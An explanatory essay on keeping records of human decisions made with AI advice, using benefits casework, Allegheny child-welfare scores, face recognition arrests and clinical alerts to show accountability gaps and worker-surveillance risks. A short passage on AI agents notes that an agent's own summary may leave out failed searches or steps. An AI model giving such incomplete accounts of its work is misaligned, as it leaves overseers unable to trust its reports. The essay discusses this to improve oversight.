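# Records of human decisions made with AI advice: accountability and the surveillance of workers

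## Why decisions made with AI advice are recorded

In a decision made with AI advice, an AI system supplies a score, ranking, recommendation, alert or draft, and a person, the decision-maker, then decides what to do. Many organisations keep a decision record of what the decision-maker saw, where the information came from, what they chose, why, and when. The record is kept for later reviewers, who may be auditors, regulators, courts, managers or people acting for the person affected. It also describes an employee at work, sometimes to the second, and an employer who holds it can use it to monitor, rank or discipline staff.

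Decisions made with AI advice are now common. Radiologists read scans that software has already marked as abnormal. Police detectives receive a name and a percentage from a face recognition search. The trade publication TechTarget describes hiring tools that conduct interviews, then transcribe, summarise and score the answers before a recruiter looks at anything. Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing a model that picks out benefit claims for review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026); the department's staff still make every decision on the claims it selects.

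An invented case, similar to the British one, illustrates the difficulty. A benefits caseworker opens a claim and sees a risk score of 82 out of 100, a model's estimate of how likely it is that the claimant has been overpaid. The caseworker decides to open an overpayment investigation.

### What the outcome leaves open

The claimant's file shows that an investigation was opened, but not whether the caseworker studied the claim and found it suspicious or approved the investigation only because the model's score was high. Later proof that the claimant was overpaid does not settle the question, because a caseworker who approves good advice without checking it also reaches a correct result.

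Researchers who study reliance on AI get round this by making people decide twice, once before they see the advice and once after. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) sets out what the two answers can reveal. If the first answer was right and the advice wrong, switching is over-reliance on the AI, and staying put is correct reliance on one's own judgement. If the first answer was wrong and the advice right, switching is correct reliance and staying put is a mistake. If the first answer and the advice agree, the method reveals nothing about reliance. In everyday casework, usually nobody writes down a first answer, so the record looks the same whether the caseworker already found the claim suspicious or had formed no view.

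Reviewers have reason to distinguish between the two. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on automated advice despite contrary evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes people acting on wrong advice and overlooking problems that the system failed to flag. In the benefits office, the first error leads staff to investigate a sound claim because it scored 82, and the second leads them to miss a real overpayment because the claim scored 9.

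People's bias towards following AI advice can be very strong. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of mammograms that inexperienced readers rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and even very experienced readers dropped from 82.3% to 45.5%. The experimenters wrote the suggestions themselves and chose how often they would be wrong, so the figures measure how people respond to supposed AI advice, not the error rate of a working clinic. A meta-analysis cited in *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of the same bias in pathology, found a smaller effect, with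 wrong advice from clinical software raising the likelihood of a wrong judgement by 26%. The strength of the bias in a particular office, with its own screens and deadlines, would have to be measured there.

One response is to hide the advice so that it cannot sway the caseworker. The DWP already does this with another model, which assesses requests for advance payments of Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people of working age. According to the ministry's own published description, *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025), staff who receive a referral see no risk rating, do not learn that a model made the referral, and get ordinary control cases mixed in with the risky ones. A record of what the caseworker saw would therefore omit the model's advice, although the model is the reason the caseworker received the request. To show the model's role, the record must start before the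 caseworker opens the file.

### Who owes an account to whom

What a record has to contain depends on who will ask for it. Mark Bovens's *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007) defines accountability as a relationship between an actor and a forum, a definition that much of the writing on AI records has since borrowed. The actor has to explain and justify their conduct, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. The process usually moves from informing through questioning to judgement. For Bovens, consequences must be possible but need not follow, because without that possibility the actor is merely volunteering information. Openness alone also falls short of accountability, because an agency can publish a great deal without any particular body having the job of scrutinising it.

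*Accountability Capture* (Chappidi, Cobbe and colleagues, 2025) applies this scheme to algorithmic systems and notes that an actor can give an account only if someone has kept the material for it. In the benefits case, the caseworker and the agency are both actors, and four forums matter most.

The claimant, who is the person affected, is the weakest forum. A claimant can ask why the investigation began, but can seldom impose anything on the agency without help from a regulator or a court. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal is a severe example. Tax officials had to review by hand the claims that a risk model had flagged, and, as Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) recounts, they received no information about why a score was high. Parents whom the authorities wrongly branded as fraudsters asked for years what they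 had done and got no answer, and the officials could hardly have given one. The scandal brought down the government in January 2021, so a political forum eventually acted, but long after the families had needed an explanation.

The employer has immediate power over the caseworker and is the forum most likely to have the record already on its own servers. Regulators and auditors look for patterns across many cases, while courts apply legal standards to a single case, and sometimes to a single employee. In November 2026 a federal judge in Kentucky refused to dismiss a wrongly arrested man's suit against a police detective, who is accused of relying on a face recognition match alone. The man points out in his complaint that the detective's own department treats matches only as leads, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026). Much will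 depend on what else the detective did before the arrest.

A similar dispute arose in Jacksonville, Florida, where software returned a North Carolina man as an 85 percent match for someone who had sold a stolen car. He spent 86 days in custody, although time cards put him at work when the sale took place. The sheriff's office denies that the match was the deciding factor, but Reason's *He Spent Over 80 Days in Jail After Florida Cops Arrested Him* (2026) identifies only one other investigative step, a photo lineup. In a related case, the American Civil Liberties Union argues that a lineup built around a false match is tainted from the start, because the software selects people who resemble the culprit. A record of the evidence the detectives had when they sought the arrest would not settle the dispute over the match's role, but it would narrow it considerably.

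Bovens identifies two complications that bear directly on records. He calls the first the problem of many eyes, in which different forums want different information and apply different standards, so the same conduct can satisfy one and fail another. The second is the problem of many hands, in which a forum faces so many contributors that it cannot tell who did what. Police in Fargo, North Dakota, encountered the problem of many hands when they arrested a Tennessee woman, who then spent more than five months in jail. The lead came from a face recognition system that a neighbouring force had bought. Fargo's police chief said that the department's leadership had not known about the system and would not have allowed its use (Sottile, 2026, *Police used AI facial recognition to arrest a Tennessee woman*). The missing information was the lead's provenance, meaning where it came from and what happened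 to it on the way.

When many people contribute to a decision, a forum can hold the whole organisation, or its head, responsible. Bovens considers it fairer to judge each person by their actual contribution, but this approach needs the most evidence. When the evidence is thin, blame tends to fall on whoever was closest to what happened.

### Where the blame lands

Elish (2019) named this tendency in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human operator with limited control over an automated system takes the blame when the system fails, which protects the technology's reputation. The control room at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant had no direct gauge for the cooling water in the steam generator, so during the 1979 accident operators inferred the level from an auxiliary tank that stayed full throughout.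 This misled them into bad decisions, and the press blamed human error.

Elish describes a later accident in which one record directed attention to the driver and another to the software. In March 2018 a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Within days, television showed footage from a camera inside the car, in which the safety driver glanced down just before the impact, and press coverage soon turned against her. Two months later the federal accident investigators published a preliminary report that drew attention to the software, which had misclassified the pedestrian. The car's factory-fitted automatic braking did not operate while Uber's system was driving. The investigators also noted that the driver had failed to brake in time. The video was accurate, but it recorded only the human half of the system, and for two months it was nearly all the public had.

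The same thing can happen on a small scale in the benefits office. If the file records only the caseworker's name, the time and the words "investigation opened", a wrongful investigation looks like one employee's mistake. If it also records the model's output of 82 and the model version, a reviewer can ask whether the model was at fault and who decided to put its output on the screen.

Experiments with mock jurors suggest that such details affect how much blame people assign. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* (2026) describes one in which 282 people judged a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed that an AI system had correctly flagged. Nearly 75% found a failure in the duty of care when the radiologist had read the scan only once, after the flag, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it both before and after the flag.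 The patient's injury, the AI advice and the radiologist's wrong conclusion were the same in both cases. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) reports an earlier experiment by members of the same team, in which both the radiologist and the AI missed the bleed. Half of the participants sided with the patient, but the share fell to a third among those who were also told how often the AI wrongly cleared a scan.

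What the AI advised can also affect how a decision is judged. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) had participants rate a doctor whose cancer patient came to harm. In two scenarios the doctor gave the same nonstandard dose of chemotherapy. American lay participants rated that choice 5.16 out of 7 for reasonableness when the AI had recommended it, and 4.74 when the doctor had overridden the AI's recommendation of the standard dose. The gap was similar among German physicians but almost absent among German lay participants. Participants were judging written vignettes, with no cross-examination or real defendant, so the size of the effect may be different in court. Still, a doctor or caseworker who cannot prove what the AI advised, or that they looked at the case themselves first, lacks evidence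 that could have counted in their favour.

### Logs and decision records

Most software automatically keeps a log, a time-ordered file of events, but a log alone does not fully document a decision made with AI advice. TechTarget distinguishes an "audit trail" from a "decision trail". An audit trail shows what happened, when, under which user's account, and whether someone approved it. A decision trail adds the evidence available, how the AI interpreted it, what the person saw, and what they accepted, changed or rejected.

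Organisations often assemble decision records from logs, but logs supply only part of what is needed. Chappidi and colleagues distinguish passive record-keeping, in which the system captures events automatically, from active record-keeping, in which a person has to enter information, such as the reason for an action. A log contains a caseworker's reasons only if the caseworker types them in. In a reply to Thokozile Phiri's *Human Oversight Is Not the Same as Human Approval* (2026), a post on a European Commission discussion site, Royce Priem observes that what a clinician saw, and whether there was still time to intervene, are available only at the moment of decision. If they are not recorded then, later paperwork cannot recover them.

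For the claim that scored 82, the log might contain four entries: claim opened and score displayed at 10:14, wage statement opened at 10:15, investigation opened at 10:17, and claim closed at 10:18. The decision record would link those entries to the score, the model version and a sentence from the caseworker about a mismatch in reported earnings.

One line of that record shows that the caseworker opened the wage statement, and no other document, two minutes before opening the investigation. The claimant, who had sent in a letter from an employer explaining the earnings, can read the line as evidence that nobody read the letter. The caseworker can use it as a defence, since it shows that they looked at the underlying papers and not just at the 82. A manager can read it as a measure of performance, two minutes per decision, and compare it with the rest of the team's times. All three readings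 are accurate, and the agency could not delete the line to prevent the third without also taking it from the claimant and the caseworker.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A record of a caseworker's decision on a claim is therefore personal data about the caseworker as well as the claimant. This is still true if a staff number replaces the caseworker's name, as long as the employer can look up whose number it is.

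## Recording what the person saw and where it came from

The first half of a decision record covers what the caseworker's screen displayed before the choice, what else the caseworker could have opened, and where all of it came from. This information is worth storing even though the data are still in the system, because looking them up later may fail, as a software fault in a child-welfare office in Pennsylvania shows.

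### A wrong score on the screen

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, has a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect, and the workers who take the calls decide which reports to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a risk model that uses hundreds of items of administrative data to produce scores from 1 to 20. For each child in a report, the model scores the risk that the authorities will place the child outside the home and the risk that someone will report the child again. The worker sees only the highest score. If any child's placement score is 18 or more, the screen also labels the investigation mandatory, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to decline it.

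The county later discovered that faulty database queries had been feeding the model zeros in place of real values, so some of the scores on workers' screens were wrong, though usually not by much. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, used the fault to find out whether workers notice bad advice. They had the score each worker saw, and they compared it with the score the model gave on corrected data. They left out reports without a score, reports the county had to investigate by law, and reports tied to an open investigation. That left 11,802 reports, containing 27,575 records of individual children.

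Workers investigated reports with similar displayed scores at different rates, so they were not simply obeying the screen. Among reports with displayed scores of 11 to 15, they chose to investigate almost 60% of those whose correct score was higher, and around 30% of the others. They opened an investigation in 66% of the cases where the screen labelled one mandatory, but in only 57% of the cases where that label was a mistake. They were worse at spotting overstated risk at lower scores.

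The workers had heard the call, and they could still look up the family's correct history in the county's data system. De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that the workers used one or both, but it is not possible to tell from the data which. The workers had also learned the job before the scores existed, so newer staff might not do as well.

This comparison was possible only because the county still had the scores that workers saw. The researchers could not recreate the fault, so they could not calculate what the faulty system would have displayed for reports made before the launch. Even the corrected scores only approximate what a working system would have displayed on the day, because case details, such as which adult is identified as the perpetrator, can later change. If the county had kept only corrected scores, a worker who declined a report with a displayed score of 6 might appear to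 have ignored a score of 19.

### Reviewability

In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) use the term "reviewability" for building decision processes so that their records allow this kind of scrutiny. They take the idea from English administrative law, where courts generally examine whether an official followed a proper process, not whether the outcome was right. A court can do that without understanding how a model works internally, as long as it can see the model's inputs and outputs and what the official relied on. The framework covers commissioning the system, building the model, making decisions and investigating them afterwards. At each stage, the organisation works out who may have to account to whom and keeps records accordingly.

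Cobbe and colleagues want records of the model's inputs and outputs during use, the information users received, and how the system presented it. They insist on recording what actually happens, because daily practice tends to differ from the written procedure.

They also warn against recording everything, because too much detail can make it hard for a reviewer to find what they need and creates privacy risks. The information should be relevant to the people likely to demand an account, accurate and complete, proportionate to the scrutiny the decision needs, and understandable to whoever will read it. But a partial record can lead people to blame the wrong party, as the camera footage did after the Uber crash.

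### Field by field

The record should include the advice exactly as displayed, with its wording, colour, position and time. The model's raw output should go in a separate field, because a benefits office might display an output of 0.82 as "82", a red bar or the words "high risk". The record should also include an entry when no advice is displayed. The Allegheny tool displayed no score for 7.5% of reports, and without such an entry a reviewer couldn't tell whether no score was displayed or the score wasn't recorded.

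A confidence figure or explanation beside the advice can change how people take it. *First Impressions* (2026), a study of AI summaries in online shopping, cites an experiment by Zhang and colleagues on estimates about housing, in which displaying the model's confidence helped people judge how far to trust it. A caseworker who sees a score of 82 with a note that the model is unsure has received different advice from one who sees the score alone. The layout of the screen can matter too, so if the page puts the score in large type at the top and the claimant's explanation behind a tab, a reviewer should be able to learn that from the record.

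It is harder to record what the caseworker could have opened but did not. This matters in English law because an official must consider all the relevant information and nothing irrelevant, as Cobbe and colleagues explain. Checking this requires both a list of the documents the caseworker opened and an inventory of the file as it stood at that moment. *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs*, which traced what doctors did after opening alerts, reports that capturing a past state of a patient's record was one of its main difficulties. The inventory also has to state which systems it covers. TechTarget gives the example of a customer account that looks active in one system while another holds a compliance block on it.

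The next fields record the model version, the interface version and the settings in force. Settings can matter as much as the model. In Allegheny, the cut-off of 18 determined whether a worker needed a supervisor's approval.

For each input to the model, the record needs the value, its source, when the source recorded it and when the model received it. Both times matter because a wage figure that is correct for March can be misleading in May. Storing the inputs would also make a fault like Allegheny's easier to find, because a reviewer could compare the zeros the model received with the family's actual history.

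The last field covers warnings. It should record each warning's text, when it appeared, and whether the caseworker had to dismiss it before continuing. Even a complete entry leaves the warning's effect uncertain. *Use of Electronic Health Record Access and Audit Logs* cautions that an action soon after an alert does not prove that the alert caused it.

### Three ways to capture a display

An organisation can photograph the screen, store the data behind it, or try to work out afterwards what it must have displayed.

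| Method | Fidelity | Storage | Intrusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screenshot | Exact for the visible part of the screen | High | High, because it includes anything else that is open |
| Stored display data plus interface version | Close, as long as the old interface still runs | Low | Confined to the decision page |
| Later reconstruction | Uncertain, and worst after a fault | Almost nothing extra | Little at the time, but it relies on other logs |

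A screenshot preserves layout and colour, and it would show a fault in the display, such as a label covering part of a number. It misses whatever was further down the page. It can also capture another claimant's file or a private message, and an employer who takes screenshots every few seconds has a nearly continuous record of what the employee does on screen all day.

With the second method, the system saves the values and text it sent to the page, and the interface version. A reviewer can later load the data into that version and see roughly what the caseworker saw. This works only if the agency can still run old versions, and it can miss faults on a particular machine.

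Anyone reconstructing what a person saw has to start from whatever databases and logs remain. The Allegheny researchers could not reproduce the faulty scores even though they knew what had gone wrong. Reconstruction also gets harder with time, because some hospitals delete their access logs after a limited period.

For most offices, stored display data is probably the best choice. Staff can occasionally take screenshots of test claims to check that the stored version matches the real page, without capturing anyone's screen during real work.

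### Displayed, opened and read

All three methods show at most that something was on the screen. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants could see an explanation of the AI's suggestion but often did not read it in detail. A record of the display would have been the same for participants who studied the explanation and those who ignored it.

Clicks add some information about what a person saw. Hospital systems already log them, and *Narrative Review of Electronic Health Record Systems in Anesthesia* describes logs of who opened which part of a patient's chart, when and from where. Lawyers use these logs in malpractice cases, where they can help establish whether a clinician saw an important note at once or hours later. Clicks are easy to collect, but they can't show whether someone saw material that appears without a click, such as the score at the top of the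 caseworker's page.

Dwell time, the time a page stays open, is an imperfect measure of attention. A page can stay open while the caseworker answers the phone, and an experienced caseworker may need only seconds to find the right line. The logs also miss work done outside the system. *Using event logs to observe interactions with electronic health records*, a review of research based on such logs, found 22 articles that raised this limitation. Seventeen articles, some of them among those 22, argued that current measures may underestimate how much clinicians use the system, for instance by undercounting the time they spend reviewing charts.

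Eye tracking comes closer to recording what a person read, but it costs much more. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports a simulation in which 38 intensive-care doctors chose drug doses for a mannequin with sepsis, received a safe or dangerous recommendation that they believed came from an AI system, and then chose again. The doctors' eyes settled on the AI screen 37% more often when the advice was dangerous. But the doctors did not pay more attention to the explanations or look back more at the patient's chart or monitor.

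Nagendran, Festor and colleagues (2024), in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour*, checked whether gaze in this simulation predicted how far the advice moved each doctor. They measured influence as

influence = (final dose − first dose) / (recommended dose − first dose)

A doctor who first chose 100 millilitres an hour, saw a recommendation of 200 and settled on 150 would score 0.5 for moving halfway to the recommendation. How often a doctor looked at the screen had no clear relation to this score, and doctors' ratings of how useful the explanations were did not match how often they had looked at them. The sample was small enough that the study could have missed a modest effect, but the result gives little reason to think a reviewer could use gaze data to tell whether advice had swayed someone.

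The doctors wore glasses with three cameras and carried a laptop in a backpack, and the equipment produced usable data for only 19 of the 38. Nagendran and colleagues add that using it on a real ward would raise privacy concerns, because the cameras record staff and patients. *Eye-Tracking Evidence That Verifiable Explanations Support Visual Evidence Checking* makes a reasonable case for eye tracking in research, where it can show whether people return to the original evidence after seeing AI advice. An agency could run such a study with volunteers to improve its screens. Making eye tracking a routine part of every decision record would fail the proportionality test.

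### Describing where information came from

Provenance is easier to follow if every system describes it the same way. *PROV-DM* (2013), a standard from the web standards consortium W3C, describes provenance in terms of entities, activities and agents. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file or a score. An activity happens over time and uses or produces entities. An agent bears some responsibility for an activity or an entity, and can be a person, an organisation or running software.

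For the claim that scored 82, the wage data are an entity. Scoring the claim is an activity that used the wage data and generated another entity, the score. The caseworker's review is a later activity that used the score and the wage statement and generated the decision to investigate. The caseworker is an agent who acted on behalf of the agency, a relation W3C calls delegation. Under W3C's definition, the agency keeps some responsibility for the outcome. The police in Fargo could have used links like these to trace their lead back to the neighbouring force's face recognition system.

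An entity in W3C's PROV standard has fixed aspects, so a car in Boston and the same car in Cambridge can be two entities. A claimant's file at 10:14 can likewise be a different entity from the file a week later, after new documents have arrived. The standard also separates use from influence. If a painter mixes paint but never puts it on the canvas, the painting does not normally derive from that paint. Similarly, a caseworker may open a wage statement and give it no weight. PROV can express this difference, but it does not specify how to establish whether the statement influenced the decision.

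Under PROV, each organisation decides what to describe. *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) proposes a fixed form called the Decision Event Schema. It is one independent researcher's proposal, and no regulator or standards body backs it. Solozobov compared it with more than 25 existing formats and found none that combined data about the model, the rules applied, the links between systems and human oversight in a single record.

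Much of the schema concerns provenance. It has fields for each input's value, source and version, for the model's identity, output and confidence, and for earlier decisions by other systems that fed into this one. Other fields record the share of expected inputs that were present, the age of the oldest input and any alerts. Some faults would still not show up in these fields. Allegheny's false zeros, for example, would probably have counted as inputs that were present.

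The schema has three evidence tiers, so that fast systems need not store everything:

| Tier | Estimated size per decision | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Lightweight | 200–500 bytes | Time, identifiers, output, whether a person overrode it |
| Sampled | 2–5 kilobytes | The above plus the inputs and a shortened account of the logic |
| Full | 5–20 kilobytes | All fields, including links to other systems and data quality |

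The lightweight tier would keep the output of 82 but not the data behind it. Solozobov designed the tiers for systems that may make thousands of decisions a second. A benefits office that keeps 500 full records a day, at 20 kilobytes each, would store only 10 megabytes a day. If the office decides to keep less, the reason should be privacy rather than storage.

To protect privacy, the schema by default replaces personal input values with hashes, short codes computed from the original data. A hash does not reveal the original value, but someone who still has that value can check that it matches. If the agency deletes the wage figure, a reviewer can no longer find out what the model received. Solozobov therefore recommends encrypting inputs that auditors must be able to read and keeping the key separately.

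The schema has no field for what the person saw. If a display fault turned the model's output of 82 into a 28 on the caseworker's screen, the record would contain only the 82. An agency that adopted the schema would have to add its own field for what the screen showed.

A well-designed form also cannot guarantee a truthful record. In *Record Sufficiency*, Brandes (2026) made 164 faulty versions of three invented decision records, with one defect in each version, and ran them through an automatic check of the record's structure. The check caught all 51 versions that lacked a required section and none of the other 113. Brandes chose the defects, so the proportions mean little. But the limit applies to any format, because an entry listing the wage statement as evidence looks the same whether or not the caseworker considered it.

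### Generated text and AI agents

Advice can also be a piece of writing, such as a summary of the claim or a draft letter. The agency should store this text word for word, because the same prompt can produce different wording on a second run and the provider may have replaced the model in the meantime. Solozobov leaves open-ended generated output out of the schema, so an agency would need to design fields for it itself.

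The main inputs are the prompt and the retrieved documents. The prompt includes what the caseworker typed and the standing instructions that the agency or provider placed ahead of it, which the caseworker may never see. Many systems then search a collection of documents and pass the best matches to the model. The record should include the passages the model received and the version of the document each came from, because a policy manual may have changed since the decision.

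TechTarget's hiring example shows why the source material has to be kept with the summary. When software summarises a job interview, a reviewer needs to know what the candidate said and what the summary left out. Suppose the benefits system summarises the claim and the caseworker never learns of the employer's letter. The search may have failed to retrieve the letter, the model may have received it and left it out, or the caseworker may have missed the line about it in the summary. Each failure needs a different remedy, and only the last concerns the caseworker's own reading. A reviewer who has just the final summary can recognise the last failure but cannot tell the first two apart.

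AI agents, which carry out a series of steps on their own, produce much longer records. Before recommending an investigation, an agent might query several databases, compare wage figures, ask a second agent to read the documents, and draft a conclusion. The record should list each step with the tool used, the data sent, the result, the time and any human approval. Solozobov describes one control system, Faramesh, that stores the actor, target and operation for every action, the policy version applied, and whether the system allowed, deferred or refused the action. It deliberately leaves out the agent's reasoning, so its records can show that the agent had permission to act but not that the action made sense.

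An agent's own summary of its work is a poor substitute for this history because it may omit a failed search or a step that went wrong. The software that runs the tools should write the log instead. But a record written only by the party under audit cannot prove that nothing is missing, according to a finding by Zhao and colleagues that Brandes cites. The log can also miss steps when an agent calls an outside service that keeps its own logs or none at all.

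The caseworker will usually see only the agent's final output, perhaps a paragraph and a button. The record therefore has to separate what the agent did from what the caseworker saw. Otherwise a reviewer might blame the caseworker for overlooking a warning at step 140 that never appeared on their screen. A history of several hundred steps also needs an index, or it won't be comprehensible in the sense Cobbe and colleagues require.

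### The caseworker's record, first half

For the claim that scored 82, the first half of the record might contain the following invented entries.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Advice as displayed | "Risk score 82 of 100", in red at the top of the claim page, 12 May, 10:14 |
| Confidence and explanation | No confidence figure; one line of explanation: "Reported earnings differ from employer data" |
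| Other information on screen | Claimant's details, payment history, titles of three documents |
| Document opened | Wage statement, 10:15 |
| Available but not opened | Employer's letter, added 6 May; tenancy agreement, added 3 February |
| Software | Model version 3.2; interface version 5.1; scores above 75 appear in red |
| Inputs to the model | Earnings reported by the claimant, 1 May; payroll data from the tax authority, 28 April |
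| Score calculated | 5 May, 02:10 |
| Warning | Banner: "Payroll data more than 10 days old"; no click required |

These entries take up little space, and all of them come from the claim page and the systems behind it. They include no screenshots and no record of where the caseworker looked. Unlike the log's four lines, they show that the employer's letter arrived the day after the model calculated the score of 82, so the score could not have reflected the letter. The caseworker could have discovered this by comparing dates, but the page showed only the letter's title, and the banner mentioned only the payroll data.

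## Recording the choice, the edits and the reasons

The second half of a decision record covers what the caseworker chose and when, any view they held before the advice, their authority to depart from it, their reasons, and what happened next.

Hospitals have long kept such records. Their prescribing software warns doctors about allergies and drug interactions, and usually asks for a reason when a doctor goes ahead anyway. Most of these alerts come from fixed rules rather than a trained model, but the doctor's position is much like the caseworker's.

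### More than accept or override

The simplest choice field has two values, accepted and overridden, but a caseworker can also modify the advice (ask for one payslip instead of opening a full investigation), defer the decision until a document arrives, or escalate it to a supervisor. A score such as 82 out of 100 isn't a recommendation by itself. Unless the office has written down what it expects staff to do at 82, nobody can say whether closing the claim would be an override.

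Even when "accepted" is a clearly defined label, treating every accepted alert as a prescription can count drug orders that no doctor signed. *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert* (Samal, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines an alert that recommended blood pressure treatment for patients with chronic kidney disease. The alert appeared 1,243 times in a trial across 15 clinics, and doctors had to accept it, defer it or give a reason for overriding it before they could continue. They overrode it 59.6% of the time. When they accepted it, the software only placed the recommended orders in a basket. Doctors then signed between 12% and 39% of the drug orders there, depending on the drug and whether it was new to the patient.

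The "overridden" label had the opposite fault, because it seems to have included some doctors who agreed with the alert. Some commented "already discussed" or "done" when they overrode it. Doctors who saw the alert ordered treatment in line with it more often than doctors who did not (49.9% against 34.6%). Some had probably dismissed the alert and then followed its advice through the ordinary ordering screen.

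Deferral was the only way to dismiss the alert without giving a reason. Doctors deferred 182 times, and in 18 of those cases they deferred again at a later visit. Samal and colleagues suggest that competing demands may explain this, but that some doctors may also have used deferral as a workaround. Each deferral should therefore have a review date, and the record should link repeated deferrals so that someone notices if a claim remains undecided.

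The record also has to cover what happens after the choice, because many reasons are promises to do something later. Slight, Seger and colleagues (2013), in *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?*, examined overrides of drug interaction alerts at primary care practices linked to two Harvard teaching hospitals. In 121 cases the reviewers considered the override appropriate and the prescriber had selected "will monitor as recommended". The patients' charts showed that the monitoring took place in only 43 of those cases (35.5%), but a reviewer who read only the stated reasons would have assumed it took place in all of them. The sample came from the 62 prescribers with the highest override rates, so the monitoring rate may be lower than among their colleagues.

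### Prior view, time and authority

To find out whether a caseworker had formed a view before seeing the score, an office would need software that withholds the score until the caseworker enters a provisional choice, such as investigate, close or unsure. This is similar to reliance experiments, in which participants answer both before and after receiving advice. Having the caseworker tick "I had already reached this conclusion" afterwards provides only weak evidence, because they have already seen the score.

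This adds a step to every claim, and hurried staff may enter "unsure" each time. Asking for a view on a random sample of claims would probably be enough to show how often the score changes minds. On the other claims, the field should state that no view was requested, so that a reviewer does not think a blank means the caseworker had no view. The field can also protect staff. Mock jurors were more lenient towards a radiologist who had read the scan before seeing the AI's flag, and a caseworker with an earlier entry could prove that they had assessed the claim before seeing the score.

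The record should hold the clock times of the display, the choice and the typed reason. A reviewer can work out from these that the caseworker took three minutes. A separate "decision time" field is unnecessary and would mainly make it easier to rank staff by speed.

Records can easily omit the caseworker's authority because everyone in the office knows the rules at the time. The explanatory notes to Britain's *Data (Use And Access) Act 2025* (2025) describe a definition for the intelligence services, under which a decision is entirely automated if the process gives no human an opportunity to accept, reject or influence it. Such an opportunity can exist on paper but be hard to use, so the record should state whether the caseworker could decline alone, whose approval they otherwise needed, whether they asked for it, and what answer they got. If a supervisor in Allegheny County refused to let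 a worker decline a high-scoring report, a record that read only "investigation opened" would make the supervisor's choice look like the worker's.

The person who enters a choice may be carrying out someone else's decision. *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts* (Alsaidan, Portlock and colleagues, 2022) quotes override comments from two Saudi hospitals, such as "allowed by doctor" and "as order by consultant dr." A record needs separate fields for who entered the choice and who made it.

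### Menus, free text and blanks

Between June 2015 and December 2017, the Saudi hospitals' software issued 4.4 million medication alerts, and users overrode 95.2% of them. To override an alert, users had to choose a reason from a menu and could then add free text. The most common choice, at 43.4%, was "physician approved override", which only repeats that an override happened. The next, at 37.7%, was an option labelled as no reason selected. Users entered free text for only 0.3% of overrides, and 68% of those entries were nonsense such as "CCCC" or "Gjgfh".

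When two clinical pharmacists checked 307 of the overrides against patients' records, they judged 79% to be appropriate. That percentage does not apply to all 4.2 million overrides, because the sample included similar numbers of most alert types, while warnings about duplicate drugs made up four fifths of the total. But the review does show that doctors can record a useless reason for a sound decision. Similarly, when Slight and colleagues examined 80 overrides where the prescriber had picked "other" and explained nothing, they found a possible reason in the patient's notes for 70 of them.

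Masud, Cimino and Colicchio (2026), in *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, examined 101,492 allergy alerts from 2023 at a large hospital in Alabama. Prescribers overrode 98.9% of them. Most of the reasons given were one of three menu options: "Interaction noted, will take precautions", "Chart Review: No action" and "Essential therapy, will take precautions". In informal conversations, physicians said that colleagues often expect an alert to be false and pick a meaningless reason, such as the default.

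The doctors often had a better reason to give. In 70% of the alerts, the patient had received the same drug before, and only 9.7% involved an exact match between the drug and the recorded allergen. Masud and colleagues list nine reasons, none of which refers to earlier use of the drug. A menu can only record reasons its designers thought of, and if the true one is missing, a busy doctor will pick any option that closes the alert.

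Free text avoids that limit and can be valuable when people write something. Aaron, McEvoy and colleagues (2018), in *Cranky comments*, used override comments to find malfunctioning alerts, partly by searching for words that suggested irritation. In the kidney disease trial, doctors wrote comments that no menu option would have captured. One complained in capitals about an alert that blocked the start of a visit, and another wrote that the alert had come too early because they had not yet met the patient. But free text takes time, and the person who reads it may not understand it. Russ, Chen and colleagues (2015), in *Design and Evaluation of an Electronic Override Mechanism for Medication Alerts*, note that pharmacists often find prescribers' override reasons ambiguous.

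For a benefits office, the best arrangement is probably a sentence of free text for the few decisions that seriously affect a claimant, a short menu for routine ones, and an option to give no reason. Choosing that option is better than typing filler such as "CCCC", which a reviewer who counts completed fields would count as a reason.

The office should also ask for reasons when staff follow the advice. The hospital systems described here prompt for a reason only when a doctor departs from it. If the benefits office copied them, the record would contain a reason for every claim a caseworker closed despite a high score, but none for a wrongful investigation that began because a caseworker trusted a high score.

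### The police justification that Parliament removed

The Data Protection Act 2018 required police forces and other law enforcement bodies to log a justification whenever someone consulted or disclosed personal data. The British Parliament abolished that requirement in 2025, partly because the recorded reasons were of so little use. According to *What is logging?*, guidance from the Information Commissioner's Office, Britain's data protection regulator, the log must still contain the date and time, the recipient of any disclosure and, as far as possible, the identity of the user.

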